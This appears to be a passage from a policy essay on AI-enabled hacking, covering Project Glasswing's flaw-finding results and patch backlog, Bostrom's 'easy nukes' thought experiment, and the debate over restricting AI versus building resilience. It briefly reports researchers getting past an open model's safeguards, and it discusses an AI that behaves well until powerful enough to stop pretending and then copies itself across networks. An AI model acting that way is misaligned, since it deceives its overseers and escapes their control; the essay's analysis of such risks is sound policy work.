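The buffer began to shrink almost at once. On April 30, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its users. By mid-September, a little over five months after Glasswing began, anyone with enough chips could run GLM-5.3, which could also build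 complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated attempts.

In the first weeks, up to May 22, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release.

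Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows the status, as of November 2, of the flaws its models found.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
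| Patched | 629 |

Only about one reported flaw in eight had a patch. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts even fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with 217 in total and only 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that VulnCheck counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes every flaw for which Anthropic knows that maintainers have released a patch. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

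Even by the larger count, the backlog is serious. That count stood at 421 in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in two months. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 that Anthropic had already reported. Some of these need no fix because they are duplicates, false alarms or harmless in practice. Among the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's later scanning service.

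More time alone would not solve this problem. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human review of findings as the bottleneck, and some maintainers had asked the company in the spring to send reports more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code moved much faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model. Paying people to maintain open-source software might therefore have protected more users than another month's delay.

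In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do and complains that Anthropic won't release the details. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks. But Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting flaws. Defenders could therefore probably have found many of these flaws with models they already had, so the delay mattered mainly because it kept a powerful way of exploiting flaws from attackers.

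VulnCheck knows of only two cases in which attackers used any of the 442 publicly listed flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. The patches may have come in time, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, so nobody can say how many attacks were prevented by finding and patching them.

### If anyone could set off a nuclear bomb

Patches and backups are useful because most cyberattacks leave a society able to repair the damage. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much worse case, which he calls "easy nukes". He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

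Most of the defenses that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would fail in that world. Shops can't screen everyone who buys a battery, and a destroyed city can't be restored from a backup. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would try to use such a weapon each year. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. Stopping 99% of attempts is very good for an email fraud filter, but a society that lost 80 cities a year could not survive for long.

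Bostrom considers four remedies: governments could hold back the technology, try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks in preparation, or build a world government that could act everywhere. It is too late to hold back the technology once the method is public, and no education or medical treatment would reach every potential killer. That leaves intense surveillance and enough global authority to keep any country from becoming a refuge. Bostrom recognizes that such powers could themselves lead to tyranny. People might also leave the cities so that each bomb killed fewer of them, but they would lose much of modern life.

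The thought experiment shows that resilience has a limit, not that AI is like easy nukes. The limit depends on how much damage one successful attack does and how many obstacles remain after the attacker has the model. Fraud and most hacking are well within the limit. A long nationwide power failure could kill many people, though the survivors could rebuild the grid. An engineered epidemic is the closest to easy nukes, since one release could spread around the world.

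Even so, a virus is harder to make than Bostrom's bomb. The attacker has to grow it, keep it alive and release it without getting caught, and governments can obstruct each step. If AI and cheap laboratory machines removed most of those steps, order screening would do little, and the choice would be closer to the one Bostrom describes. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create them.

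### Systems that act without an attacker

An AI system might also cause a disaster that nobody intended. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger. People have often adapted when criminals used new tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident, and think that stronger computer security and better protection of infrastructure would also limit the harm from an AI that acted against its owner's wishes. They call a catastrophe caused by such an AI speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle whether it is. They expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early.

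That describes a careful company better than it describes a person who downloads a model and lets it run. It also barely addresses a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop pretending. Kapoor and Narayanan treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect researchers to detect it, partly with AI's help. If they are wrong, defenses built for human criminals might not hold against a system that could copy itself thousands of times and search every network for a weakness.

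Most of the measures they propose to prepare for misuse would help in any future, including stronger democratic institutions, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they also want more competition, open model releases and wide access to AI for defense, which they concede could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if AI developed differently from what they expect, though that would be too late for models that developers had already published.

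### Whether restriction and preparation compete

Toner was answering a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that stop models from helping with attacks, all to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other malicious people. They have a separate plan for rivalry between states, in which each country deters the others from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects.

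They reply to advocates of resilience that attackers have the advantage in the fields that matter most. A power company may leave a known flaw unpatched for years because it can't shut down its equipment, and a virus can spread long before anyone has a vaccine. If they are right, giving the same AI to attackers and defenders would not leave them equally strong. Glasswing's backlog supports this view for volunteer-run software, though Mozilla's quick repairs show that it isn't true of every defender.

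The two policies mostly conflict over how long restrictions should last. Toner opposes withholding a fixed capability forever. But she would keep the delay between closed models and their open equivalents, and many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want a delay of only a year or two. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly treats export controls as a way to gain time, which governments then have to decide how to use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) calls adaptation a crucial complement to policies that limit what AI can do.

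Glasswing combined restricted access with software fixes. The partners had a head start only because Anthropic restricted the model, and the restriction would have protected few people if the partners had not fixed their software. AISI makes a related point that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives advance notice of what people will soon be able to do without a company's safeguards. Governments can benefit from both the head start and the advance notice without believing that they can stop the spread permanently.

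But restrictions can also keep defenders out. A small hospital was unlikely to be among the first 50 partners, and it can't prepare with a model it isn't allowed to use. One remedy is to widen access in stages. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its program for verified security professionals into three levels of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Biology may call for a different order, with vaccines and protective equipment in place before more people get the capability, because a hospital can't protect its patients from a new virus the way it can patch its software.
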